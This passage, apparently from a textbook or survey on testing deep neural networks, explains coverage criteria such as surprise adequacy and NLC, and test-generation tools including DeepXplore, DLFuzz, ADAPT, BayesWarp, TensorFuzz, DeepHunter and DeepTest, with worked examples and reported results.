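Ten classes, four clusters per class, five layers and 200 buckets per layer give 40,000 buckets to reach, many of which may be unreachable. In a layer of ten neurons, the Jaccard similarity can take at most 33 values, so most of the 200 buckets will stay empty whatever the tests. A second version, activation-based coverage, finds the cluster's training image whose path is most similar to the test's. It then replaces the similarity with the distance between that image's activations and the test's along the abstract path. Both versions need the network's weights as well as its activations.

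### Distance from the training activations

A tester can also compare a new input with what the network processed in training. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argue that a network is more likely to go wrong on unfamiliar inputs, so a good test suite should range from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones. They measure an input's surprise by comparing its activation trace, the list of activations it produces, with the traces of the training data.

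The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one. It places a small bell curve on each training trace, averages the curves into a density f, and takes

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

A trace in a sparse region has a low density and therefore a high surprise. The distance-based version is for classifiers. It finds the nearest training trace in the class that the network predicts for x, and calls the distance to it dist_a. From that training trace, it then measures the distance dist_b to the nearest trace in any other class:

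DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

If a new input's trace is 2 units from the nearest trace in its predicted class, and that trace is 4 units from the nearest trace of another class, the surprise is 2/4, or 0.5. If the first distance were 6 units instead, the surprise would be 1.5.

To turn surprise into coverage, the tester chooses an upper limit U, divides the range from 0 to U into equal buckets, and counts the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With U = 2 and 1,000 buckets, a surprise of 0.5 falls in the 250th. The limit is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising without being a valid or useful test, such as a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs. Each test falls in at most one bucket, so covering all 1,000 buckets requires at least 1,000 tests.

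Surprise separates ordinary inputs from many adversarial ones. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart by their surprise values alone, using 1,000 examples of each kind, and tested them on another 9,000 of each. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, the best results were 100% for MNIST and 94.53% for CIFAR-10. These results support using surprise to measure how unfamiliar an input is, but an unfamiliar input does not always expose an error.

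Cluster-based coverage has no fixed number of buckets. It starts a new cluster whenever a layer's activations are further than a threshold from those of earlier tests, and the score is the number of clusters. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa published a criterion in 2023 that does not use the tested network's activations. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues describe it as mapping the inputs into the latent space of a variational autoencoder and measuring how many combinations of latent features the tests cover. A tester with query-only access could use it, but it measures the variety of the inputs, not which parts of the network they exercised.

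### NLC, a criterion without thresholds

The activation-based criteria above all turn continuous numbers into countable units, and most of them require the tester to choose a threshold, a number of sections or a bucket size. Yuan and colleagues found that these choices largely determine the result. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the test images added almost nothing to neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25, because the training images had already activated nearly every neuron. With top-10 patterns, by contrast, each of the 10,000 test images produced a new pattern. For cluster-based coverage, a threshold that suited a CIFAR-10 network put every ImageNet image in its own cluster.

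Yuan and colleagues listed eight requirements for a good coverage criterion. It should treat activations as continuous values and account for how neurons vary together, how a layer's activations are distributed, and how densely they are packed. It should also be able to use training data, run as matrix operations, need little computation to update after each new test, and require no settings. They judged that only their own criterion, neural coverage (NLC), met all eight. They first posted it in 2021 and presented it at a software engineering conference in 2023.

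NLC measures how widely the activations in a layer spread and how they move together. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. The covariance of two neurons a and b is

cov(a, b) = average over the tests of (a − mean of a) · (b − mean of b)

It is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer with m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all m × m covariances and divides by m². The score of the network is the sum over its layers:

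NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) · Σ |cov(a, b)|

In the four-neuron example, the first neuron has a variance of 0.16, the third has a variance of 0.09, and their covariance is −0.12. The absolute value of the covariance is counted twice, once in each order, so the total is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.49 and the layer's score is 0.49/16, or about 0.03. The covariance is negative because the first neuron is high when the third is low, a relationship that neuron coverage does not measure.

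To compare criteria, Yuan and colleagues made 10,000 and 100,000 noisy copies of 100 test images. They assumed that the 10,000 original test images were more diverse than either set of copies and should therefore score higher. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose above its training-data level by 2.15 percentage points with the original images, 2.52 points with the smaller set of copies and 4.54 points with the larger. NLC rose by 1.03, 0.05 and 0.47 respectively. Most earlier criteria thus seemed to respond to the number of inputs, and only NLC gave the assumed order throughout.

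### The 2026 review of NLC

In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, designed the surprise criteria, which Yuan and colleagues had rated below NLC, but readers can check the main objections by hand.

Adding tests to a suite should never lower its coverage, but it can lower the variance of a neuron's activations. Suppose two tests give a neuron the activations +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

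Yuan and colleagues noticed that the score could fall, so they updated it only when a test raised it. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score stays at 100 because the other two tests would lower it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25, and adding the other two raises it to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect in practice by shuffling the test images 20 times for three networks on each of two datasets. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These differences are much smaller than the one in the example, but they could reverse a comparison between two similar test suites.

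NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the sum over layers, so new behaviour in any other layer hardly changed the score. They suggest reporting each layer separately, as software tools report coverage file by file.

Another objection is that the sum of absolute covariances can be the same for quite different relationships between neurons. In one of the review's examples, three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one version, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, the first and third have a covariance of 2. All other covariances are zero. The absolute values in the covariance matrix add up to 16 either way. Kim and colleagues propose using the determinant of the matrix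 instead, which is 56 in the first version and 48 in the second. They acknowledge that it takes more computation and would not solve the other problems. Another weakness is that a single neuron that never activates makes the determinant of its whole layer zero.

The review also rejects ranking test suites by an assumed correct order. Whether noisy copies of 100 images are less diverse than 10,000 originals depends on how one measures diversity. Kim and colleagues compared histograms of the activations and found a divergence of only 0.00006, where 0 means identical, between copies of 100 randomly chosen images and the full test set. Copies of 100 images from a single cluster had a divergence of 0.011, but Yuan and colleagues had chosen their images at random. The similar histograms make the assumed order doubtful, though they do not prove that the copies are as varied as the originals.

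Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that a test suite that finds more errors should have higher coverage. They added adversarial noise to 1,000 test images, keeping it too weak to change the network's answers, and expected these images to have lower coverage than the full test set. On several criteria, the noisy images had higher coverage. On the ResNet, noise from the Carlini–Wagner attack raised boundary coverage by 3.33 percentage points, while all 10,000 test images did not raise it. Yuan and colleagues concluded that boundary coverage responds to unfamiliar noise rather than to errors.

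Kim and colleagues reply that coverage differs from the ability to find errors. A suite made up entirely of edge cases may expose many errors and still exercise little of the network. They also doubt that the noisy images are weak tests, because the noise moves the images closer to the decision boundary. To check, they used 101 mutants, which are networks into which a tool had inserted faults. The original CIFAR-10 test images exposed 44 of the mutants, and images with noise that left the answers unchanged exposed 46. This difference is too small to show that the noisy images are better tests, but it does not support the assumption that they are worse.

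Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on nested test suites, where each suite contains all the tests of the previous one plus some new ones. Each suite is then at least as strong as the one before it, so researchers can measure how clearly each criterion responds to the added tests without having to assume which suite is stronger.

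## Generating tests from the gradients of internal neurons

A coverage score identifies the neurons that no test has activated, but the tester still needs inputs that activate them. With white-box access, the tester can compute how an idle neuron responds to each input number and change a seed to activate it, as in the toy network's error in bright light. In 2017, Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore, which does this automatically while also looking for wrong answers. Later tools kept much of its design and changed the parts that worked least well.

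### DeepXplore step by step

DeepXplore avoids the oracle problem by comparing several networks built for the same task, such as three networks of different designs that recognize digits. If the networks give different answers for an input that has only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, so testers can detect an error without labeling the input. Software engineers call this differential testing and have used it to find bugs in C compilers and PDF viewers.

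The tool works through a list of unlabelled seeds. For each one, it does the following:

1. Check that all the networks put the seed in the same class, c.
2. Pick one network at random as the one that should change its answer.
3. Pick at random a neuron that no saved test has activated.
4. Compute the gradient of an objective that combines both aims.
5. Alter the gradient so that the change to the input obeys the tester's constraints.
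6. Add the altered gradient, multiplied by a step size, to the input.
7. Run all the networks on the new input. If the chosen network now disagrees with the others, save the input, record the neurons it activated and move on to the next seed. Otherwise, return to step 3.

DeepXplore checks its neuron coverage after each saved test and keeps cycling through the seeds until it reaches the tester's target. The published algorithm doesn't limit the number of steps from each seed, but the experiments must have used a limit, because many seeds never led to a disagreement.

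The objective in step 4 is

objective(x) = Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here Fⱼ(x)[c] is the probability that the chosen network j gives to class c, the sum runs over all the other networks, and fₙ(x) is the activation of the idle neuron n. Raising the objective keeps the other networks confident in c, makes network j less confident, and raises the neuron's activation.

The tester controls the search with four settings. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on lowering network j's confidence relative to keeping the others confident. A larger λ₂ favours activating new neurons over finding disagreements. A larger step size s speeds up the search but can make it jump back and forth over the best point. A higher activation threshold t makes neurons harder to activate. Pei and colleagues timed the search for the first disagreement with λ₂ at 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. On all five of their datasets, 0.5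 was the fastest and 3 the slowest, so more weight on activating new neurons delayed the first disagreement.

### One step worked through

Suppose that networks A and B each receive two numbers, a and b, and answer "car" if their score is above 0.5:

score in A = 0.4 + 0.5a

score in B = 0.3 + 0.8b

Network A also has a hidden neuron with the activation max(0, a − b − 0.3). To keep the arithmetic short, this neuron does not affect the score. For the seed a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.62, so both output "car". The neuron's activation is zero because a − b − 0.3 = −0.1.

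DeepXplore picks B as the network whose answer should change. With λ₁ = 1, the disagreement part of the objective is A's score minus B's, and its gradient is (0.5, −0.8). A step of size 0.2 raises a by 0.1 and lowers b by 0.16, which gives (0.7, 0.24). A now scores 0.75 and still answers "car", but B scores 0.492 and no longer does. The neuron's sum has risen to 0.16, which makes it active, so the step has produced both a disagreement and a newly covered neuron.

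The coverage term contributed nothing to this result, because an inactive ReLU neuron has a gradient of zero. The neuron switched on only because the direction that separated the two networks also happened to increase the neuron's sum before the ReLU. If the tool instead uses the gradient of that sum, which is (1, −1), and λ₂ = 0.1, the total gradient becomes (0.6, −0.9). The step leads to (0.72, 0.22), where the neuron's activation is 0.2.

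Zero gradients are probably a smaller problem in the early layers of image networks, because Pei and colleagues count each filter's whole output as one neuron. A filter is a small pattern detector applied at every position in the picture. For VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, they give 14,888 neurons, which equals the 5,696 filter outputs in its filter and pooling layers plus the 9,192 neurons in its fully connected layers, where each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. One "neuron" in an early layer therefore covers thousands of activations across the picture. If the tool averages them, the gradient vanishes only when the filter is inactive everywhere. A neuron in a fully connected layer has just one activation, and Pei and colleagues found some neurons in those layers very hard to activate.

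### Constraints on the input

Without constraints, the gradient could change any pixel by any amount. DeepXplore's lighting constraint replaces the gradient with its average over all pixels, so every pixel changes by the same amount, getting brighter if the average is positive and darker if it is negative. Another constraint keeps the gradient only inside one small rectangle, to imitate an object blocking the lens. A third imitates dirt on the lens with small squares that can only get darker.

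For Android apps, DeepXplore may add but not remove entries in the manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components. The code therefore stays the same, and the app keeps the permissions it needs. In one example, DeepXplore added a Bluetooth feature and other entries to a malicious app's manifest, and a classifier then marked the app as harmless.

The lighting constraint narrows the search more than is apparent from the formula. Except for pixels that reach pure black or white, the tool can only brighten or darken the picture uniformly. The idle neuron can affect whether the picture gets brighter or darker, but it cannot add a shape or change a colour. Pei and colleagues used only this constraint in their experiments on images, apart from a set of example pictures.

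### What DeepXplore found in 2017

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, with 132,057 neurons in total by their count. For each network, the table shows how many disagreement-causing inputs the tool found from 2,000 random seeds, the average time it took to reach 100% neuron coverage on a laptop, and how many seeds it used to reach that coverage.

| Task | Disagreements found, by network | Time to full coverage | Seeds for full coverage |
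|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 | 6.6–7.6 s | 9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 | 42.7–45.3 s | 35 |
| Steering | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 | 9.8–12.3 s | 12 |
| Malicious PDF files | 1,103; 789; 1,253 | 23.2–31.1 s | 6 |
| Malicious Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 152.9–196.4 s | 16 |

Full coverage means less than it seems to for the image networks, because Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers, which were very hard to activate. Those layers contain 62% of the neurons in VGG-16.

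DeepXplore compared its tests with equal numbers of randomly selected test images and adversarial examples. Each set was 1% the size of the original test set. DeepXplore's tests covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the random images and 33.2% more than the adversarial examples. Some of this gain may come from images that people couldn't recognize, since invalid inputs can also raise coverage.

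Developers can add the failures to the training data. Pei and colleagues labelled 100 new digit images by majority vote of the networks, added them to the 60,000 originals and trained three digit readers for five more passes. This improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images. The digit readers in the main experiments already got 98.3% to 99.0% of test images right, so a 3-point gap implies that the retrained network started out weaker or that the other images reduced accuracy.

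Pei and colleagues also used DeepXplore to find mislabelled training data. They trained one network to classify digits using clean data and another using data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They then generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, and searched for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The method needs a network trained on clean data, which a developer with corrupted data may not have.

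### What the coverage term changed

DeepXplore's search has two aims, so its results do not show how much the coverage aim contributed. To separate them, Pei and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 digit seeds with λ₂ = 0, which switches off the coverage term, and with λ₂ = 1, three times each. In the table, "diversity" is the sum of all pixel changes between a generated image and its seed, averaged over the images.

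| Run | Diversity: off | Diversity: on | Neuron coverage: off | Neuron coverage: on | Failures: off | Failures: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 | 283.3 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 871 | 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 | 253.2 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 789 | 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 | 182.7 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 734 | 658 |

Adding the coverage term raised the diversity of the tests by 7% to 30% and reduced the number of failures found by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues accept finding fewer failures because many of those found without the term could share one cause. They also argue that the small rise in coverage, about one percentage point, made the tests much more varied.

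The diversity measure does not support that argument well. It measures how far each image moved from its own seed, not how much the images differ from one another or how many distinct errors they expose. Since this experiment used only lighting changes, a greater distance means stronger brightening or darkening. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average change per pixel in the first run grew from about 0.30 to 0.36. The coverage term pushed the images further from their seeds and reduced the number of failures, but the experiment does not establish whether the remaining failures had more causes.

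### Errors that a comparison of networks misses

Differential testing needs at least two networks for the same task, and they must differ enough for the tool to find inputs on which they disagree. Pei and colleagues tested this by comparing a small digit reader with altered copies of itself, using 100 seeds and at most 1,000 steps. When the copy's training data differed by one image out of 60,000, the tool found no disagreement. Finding one took 616 steps on average when the data differed by 100 images and 257 when they differed by 10,000. When the copy had one more filter in each filter layer, it took only about 70 steps.

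A more serious limit is that the method cannot detect an error that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues consider such errors unlikely, because different teams usually build and train their networks independently. But teams often train on the same public data, as Pei and colleagues did for each task, and a condition missing from those data is missing from every network's training. If none of the training photographs shows a clown, three classifiers could all mistake a clown for a car. The success of transfer attacks is further evidence that networks share mistakes.

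In a later version of the paper for *Communications of the ACM*, Pei and colleagues add that DeepXplore covers only a few kinds of image change. Shadows cast by other objects remained an open problem, and gradients for snow or rain are hard to compute, though they suggest that generative adversarial networks could supply them. They also note that a local search from seeds can never guarantee that a network has no errors.

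### DLFuzz: testing a single network

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for several networks by comparing a network's answer for a changed image with its answer for the original. If the change is too small to see, both images should get the same answer, so a different answer means that at least one of the two is wrong. DLFuzz's objective is

objective(x) = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) − c + λ · (n₁ + … + n₁₀)

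where c is the network's confidence in its original answer, c₁ to c₄ are its confidences in the next four classes, and n₁ to n₁₀ are the activations of ten chosen neurons. The first part pushes the image out of its original class, as an ordinary attack would, and the neurons add the structural aim.

DLFuzz also keeps more of its intermediate results. If a changed image activates enough new neurons and its distance from the original stays below 0.02, the tool saves it as a starting point for further changes, so one original can lead to many failures. The tool gradually lowers the number of new neurons it requires because they become rarer as the search goes on.

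Guo and colleagues tried four rules for choosing the neurons: pick those that past tests activated most often, those activated least often, those with the largest weights, or those close to the threshold. The four performed about equally well. The default rule picks the neurons activated most often, although DeepXplore had been built to find inactive ones. Guo and colleagues justify this default by analogy with ordinary software, where they say frequently run code is more likely to contain defects.

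The DLFuzz paper compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on six of the networks from the DeepXplore study, using 20 random images for each. On average, DLFuzz found 338.59% more failures, with 89.82% smaller changes to the images and 2.86% higher neuron coverage. It also took 20.11% less time per failure. It was slower only on ResNet-50, where choosing from 94,056 neurons raised its time to 16.7 seconds per failure, compared with 10.5 for DeepXplore.

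The failure counts are the least informative of these results. DeepXplore moves to the next seed as soon as it finds one disagreement, and on the digit networks it found 20 failures from 20 seeds, the maximum for a single pass. DLFuzz continued with the same images and found at least 47, but many of the extra failures may be near-copies of one another.

Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 failing inputs from DLFuzz and found none whose true class had changed. In Riccio and Tonella's later study, people agreed with this for handwritten digits but not for blurred house numbers. DLFuzz's small changes also keep its inputs close to the seeds, as a perturbation budget does in an output-only search.

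### Learning which neurons to choose

DeepXplore picks inactive neurons and DLFuzz's default rule picks frequently activated ones, but neither choice is best for every network. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) presents ADAPT, a tool that learns a rule for choosing neurons while it tests.

ADAPT describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether it lies in the last quarter of the layers, whether its weights are among the largest 10%, and whether any test has activated it. A rule for choosing neurons is a list of 29 numbers between −1 and 1, one per feature. A neuron's score is the sum of the numbers for the features it has, and ADAPT uses the ten neurons with the highest scores. If a rule gives 0.9 to neurons in the last quarter of the layers and −0.2 to neurons that no test has activated,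 a neuron with both features scores 0.7 from these two features.

ADAPT starts with 100 random rules and records which neurons each one covers. It then selects 50 rules from the latest 300 records. It first takes the smallest group that together covers the most neurons, then fills the remaining places with the rules that have the highest individual coverage. To make a new rule, ADAPT picks two of the selected rules at random, takes each of the 29 numbers from one or the other, and adds a little random noise. It repeats this until it has 100 new rules, then tests again.

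Lee and colleagues used the same search to test ADAPT and several fixed rules for choosing neurons. The search follows only the gradients of the ten chosen neurons and has no term for wrong answers, so the experiment compares ways of choosing neurons rather than the complete DeepXplore and DLFuzz tools. The table shows the results for VGG-19, with ten seeds and an hour of testing for each. Each new pair of seed and wrong answer counts as a distinct wrong label.

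| Neurons chosen | Failures per seed | Distinct wrong labels | Seeds that led to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT's learned rules | 5,301.0 | 265 | 10 |
| DLFuzz: most often activated | 4,713.2 | 9 | 8 |
| DLFuzz: three rules in turn | 2,131.0 | 100 | 9 |
| Random | 1,135.0 | 56 | 6 |
| DeepXplore: never activated | 695.4 | 25 | 5 |

Always choosing the busiest neurons produced thousands of failures but only nine different wrong labels, because the tool kept choosing the same neurons and made very similar images. On this network, ranking the methods by neuron coverage gave the same order as ranking them by distinct wrong labels, but a different order from ranking them by number of failures.

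Across four networks and two coverage criteria, choosing neurons at random led to more failures than DeepXplore's rule of choosing never-activated ones in six of eight comparisons, which is a problem for the original idea. This may be partly because an idle ReLU neuron has a zero gradient. On VGG-19, ADAPT's learned rules also gave lower priority to neurons that no test had activated. On the two digit readers, they gave lower priority to the neurons that tests activated most often, which DLFuzz prefers. On three of the four networks, the most useful feature for choosing a neuron was its position in the last quarter of the layers.

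ADAPT ranked first on 21 of the study's 24 measures. It found failures from 86% of the seeds, compared with 69% for the best fixed rule. Lee and colleagues kept the changes small, with an average distance limit of 0.05, so these failures too lie close to the seeds.

### Choosing neurons that affect the answer

A neuron can be easy to activate yet have little effect on the network's answer. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, therefore choose neurons by their share of responsibility for errors. Their tool, DeepSensor, adds slight noise to an image, measures how much the loss changes, and divides that change among the neurons using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint gain.

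The Shapley value averages what a neuron adds to every possible group of other neurons. Suppose the loss rises by 1.0 when neurons P and Q are both working, by 0.6 with only P, by 0.2 with only Q, and not at all with neither. P adds 0.6 on its own and 0.8 when it joins Q, so its value is 0.7. Q adds 0.2 on its own and 0.4 when it joins P, so its value is 0.3. Jin and colleagues call a neuron "excitable" if its value exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, only P is excitable. A network with 268 neurons has about 10⁸⁰ groups, so a tool can only estimate these values.

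DeepSensor then looks for small changes to an input that activate as many excitable neurons as possible. Jin and colleagues report that it found about 1.2 times as many errors from adversarial inputs as earlier tools, and about five times as many errors caused by corrupted training data. They also compared 500 images of the digit 9 with altered versions that the network got wrong, and the altered versions activated many more excitable neurons. This difference partly follows from the definition of excitable neurons, which are the ones that raise the loss when the image changes slightly.

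### BayesWarp: changing the regions that decide the answer

*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, June 2026) presents BayesWarp, a tool whose objective does not involve neurons. BayesWarp uses gradients to find the parts of a picture that matter most to the network's answer, and changes only those. It first computes a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the answer. It then keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, draws boxes around connected groups of them, merges boxes that overlap or lie close together, and limits the total area to 60% of the picture.

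Inside these boxes, BayesWarp adjusts brightness on a coarse grid and smooths the result. The grid has 16 cells for ImageNet photographs, four for CIFAR-10 and only one for handwritten digits, so on a digit the tool can only brighten or darken the whole region. The objective compares the network's probability for a chosen wrong class with its probability for the original class:

f = w · P(wrong) − (1 − w) · P(original), where w = P(wrong) / (P(wrong) + P(original))

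Duan and colleagues describe w as an adaptive weight that gradually shifts the search from weakening the original answer to strengthening the wrong one. But w cancels when the formula is multiplied out, leaving f = P(wrong) − P(original). If P(wrong) is 0.1 and P(original) is 0.8, both versions give −0.7. The search therefore follows the margin between the two classes, much as Square Attack does.

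BayesWarp uses Bayesian optimisation instead of following a gradient. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the objective for an untried change and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The tool then tries whichever of 32 random candidates has the highest sum of prediction and uncertainty. A change with a predicted value of −0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.3 is therefore chosen over one with a predicted value of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.05. This keeps the search from settling too early on one kind of failure. The tool also gives each wrong class its own share of the budget, starting with the most likely.

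Duan and colleagues compared BayesWarp with ADAPT and two other neuron-based tools, SUNTest and NSGen, on 100 seeds per dataset with 10,000 changes per seed. The table shows the average number of failures over five runs, rounded to the nearest ten, for the best of the three kinds of saliency map they tried. Dashes mark untested combinations.

| Network | ADAPT | SUNTest | NSGen | BayesWarp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
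| LeNet-5 (digits) | 1,540 | 1,650 | – | 3,830 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | – | 2,090 | 4,120 | 4,750 |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | – | 1,980 | 4,090 | 5,260 |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 3,940 | – | 4,630 | 6,150 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 2,840 | – | 4,390 | 6,240 |

BayesWarp found failures from every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet seed. On LeNet-5, it found failures from at most 49% of the seeds, compared with 24% for ADAPT. On VGG19, its best version needed 27% to 30% less time per failure than the other two tools. BayesWarp also reached higher top-k neuron coverage than tools designed to increase coverage, although its objective doesn't include any neurons.

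Duan and colleagues count any change in the network's answer as a failure, and they call these failures violations of stability rather than of correctness. They checked the images with automatic similarity scores, but the tool can change up to 60% of a picture, so some of the altered images may really belong to a different class.

BayesWarp needs white-box access only to compute a saliency map, which uses gradients to pick out a region of the input. It then chooses each change within that region using only the network's outputs, without trying to activate particular neurons. Its lead over ADAPT, SUNTest and NSGen is therefore evidence that knowing which parts of an input a network is sensitive to helps find failures, but not that activating more neurons does.

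## Generating tests by mutation and by constraint solving

A tester can try to activate an idle neuron by following its gradient, or by using one of two techniques from ordinary software testing. In fuzzing, the tester changes inputs at random and keeps those that produce new behavior. In constraint solving, the tester writes the network's calculation as equations and inequalities and computes an input that satisfies them.

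### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzers for ordinary programs, such as AFL and libFuzzer, alter files at random, for example by flipping bits. They keep an altered file if it makes the program run code that no earlier file reached. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, credit such tools with finding thousands of bugs, many of them decades old. A coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks repeats these steps:

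1. Choose an input from a pool, which at first holds only seeds that the network handles correctly.
2. Alter it slightly at random.
3. Run the network on the result.
4. If the answer has changed, record a failure.
5. If the answer is the same but coverage has grown, add the altered input to the pool.

Because of the last step, small changes can add up. Suppose a fuzzer starts testing the toy network from the readings 0.6 and 0.2, changing each reading by at most 0.25 per round with no limit on the total. Changing them to 0.8 and 0.45 leaves the answer at "left" but raises the first neuron's activation from 1.0 to 1.15. If the criterion divides each neuron's range into sections 0.1 wide, this counts as new coverage and the fuzzer keeps the picture. From there it can reach 1.0 and 0.7, which activates the second neuron, and then 1.0 and 0.9, where the network wrongly answers "right". With plain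 neuron coverage, the fuzzer would have discarded the picture with readings 0.8 and 0.45 because it activates no new neuron.

### TensorFuzz and DeepHunter

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) was among the first tools to fuzz neural networks this way. It records the activations of a chosen layer, often just the class scores, as a list of numbers, and keeps a new input if its list is further than a set distance from every list recorded so far. This works for almost any network design because it doesn't require a rule for when a single neuron counts as tested.

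Odena and Goodfellow first looked for numerical errors. They trained a digit reader with a deliberately careless loss calculation that could produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for operations such as zero divided by zero. No image in the dataset triggered the error. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while ten runs of random search with 100,000 samples each never did. They point out that a gradient would be hard to use here because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number".

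The next TensorFuzz test compared a digit classifier with a copy whose numbers had been shortened from 32 to 16 bits, as developers often do to run networks on phones. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. When TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4, it found disagreements near 70% of the images tried, while random search with the same number of changes found none. TensorFuzz also ran for 24 hours on a small language model trained on Shakespeare and got it to produce six of ten forbidden words, compared with one for random search.

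DeepHunter is built for larger image classifiers and does more to keep its images recognisable. It can change an image's contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or shift, scale, shear or rotate it. An image may go through only one of the last four changes, and only once, because repeated shifts and rotations soon make it meaningless. The other four may be repeated as long as they either affect only a small share of the pixels or change no pixel by more than a set amount. With limits of 2% and 20%, for example, 15 pixels of a 784-pixel digit could change freely, or every pixel could change by less than 51 of 255 brightness steps.

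Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on each of seven networks with each of six criteria. The table gives the average coverage across the networks and the total number of failures. Bottom-k coverage counts neurons that were among the least active in their layer.

| Criterion guiding the search | Coverage from seeds | Coverage after fuzzing | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
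| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Neuron boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong neuron activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k neuron | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k neuron | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

Neuron coverage did worst, and on one network, a ResNet-20, it led to no failures. After 24 batches, no new image raised the coverage score, so DeepHunter stopped adding to its pool and every later image was only one change away from an image already there. Top-k coverage rose by only four points but led to more failures than k-multisection coverage, which rose by 47. These counts compare the criteria only with one another, so they don't show how much coverage guidance improves on an unguided fuzzer.

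Later fuzzers mostly changed how the tool picks its alterations. *CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) uses a generative model that converts an image to another style and back, which returns a slightly different image. It keeps the new image only if its cosine similarity to the original, computed with a separate image-recognition network, is above 0.9. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes other fuzzers that plan sequences of changes with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, or evolve them with genetic algorithms.

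### Relations that replace the oracle

A classifier should give the same answer for a slightly altered image, but a network that steers a car outputs an angle, and the angle may change a little without any error. DeepTest, an early tool for such networks, handles this with a metamorphic relation. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the general form:

p(f(i)) = g(p(i))

Here p is the program, i is an input, f is a change to the input and g is the change in the output that should follow. For a program that computes sines, one such relation is sin(−x) = −sin(x). A tester can run the program on 0.73 and −0.73 and check that one result is the negative of the other, without knowing the sine of either. For a steering network, f could add fog to a road image, and g would leave the steering angle unchanged.

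Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, loosened this relation because a car can safely steer at slightly different angles. Their version is

(human angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ · MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ sets the tolerance. The human angle comes from the original image, so DeepTest still needs labelled seeds, but nobody has to label the altered images.

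Tian and colleagues tested three networks from a public self-driving competition and reported mean squared errors of 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, the sharpest possible turn. At their main setting, λ = 5, the tolerance was wide enough that a network's steering angle could be off by 12.5 to 18 degrees before DeepTest flagged an error.

DeepTest searches for combinations of changes that raise neuron coverage. It applies two random changes to an image and keeps the result if coverage grows. When it makes further variants of the same image, it prioritizes the kinds of change that have already worked. Starting from 100 seed images, this raised one network's coverage from 46% to 88% with 254 images. Applying seven kinds of change separately, at ten strengths each, produced 7,000 images but only 75% coverage.

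DeepTest reported 6,339 errors: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 820 from the guided search and 330 from simple changes such as blurring. The researchers inspected the reports and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms. But 4,112 of the errors came from one network in fog and probably share a cause, so the total is a poor measure of how many faults the networks had.

For simple changes, DeepTest counted errors only if the network's average error on all images with that change stayed close to its average on the originals. This excludes strong rotations, where the correct steering angle may differ. It also excludes harmless changes that the network handles badly in general, though a tester would want to know about that weakness.

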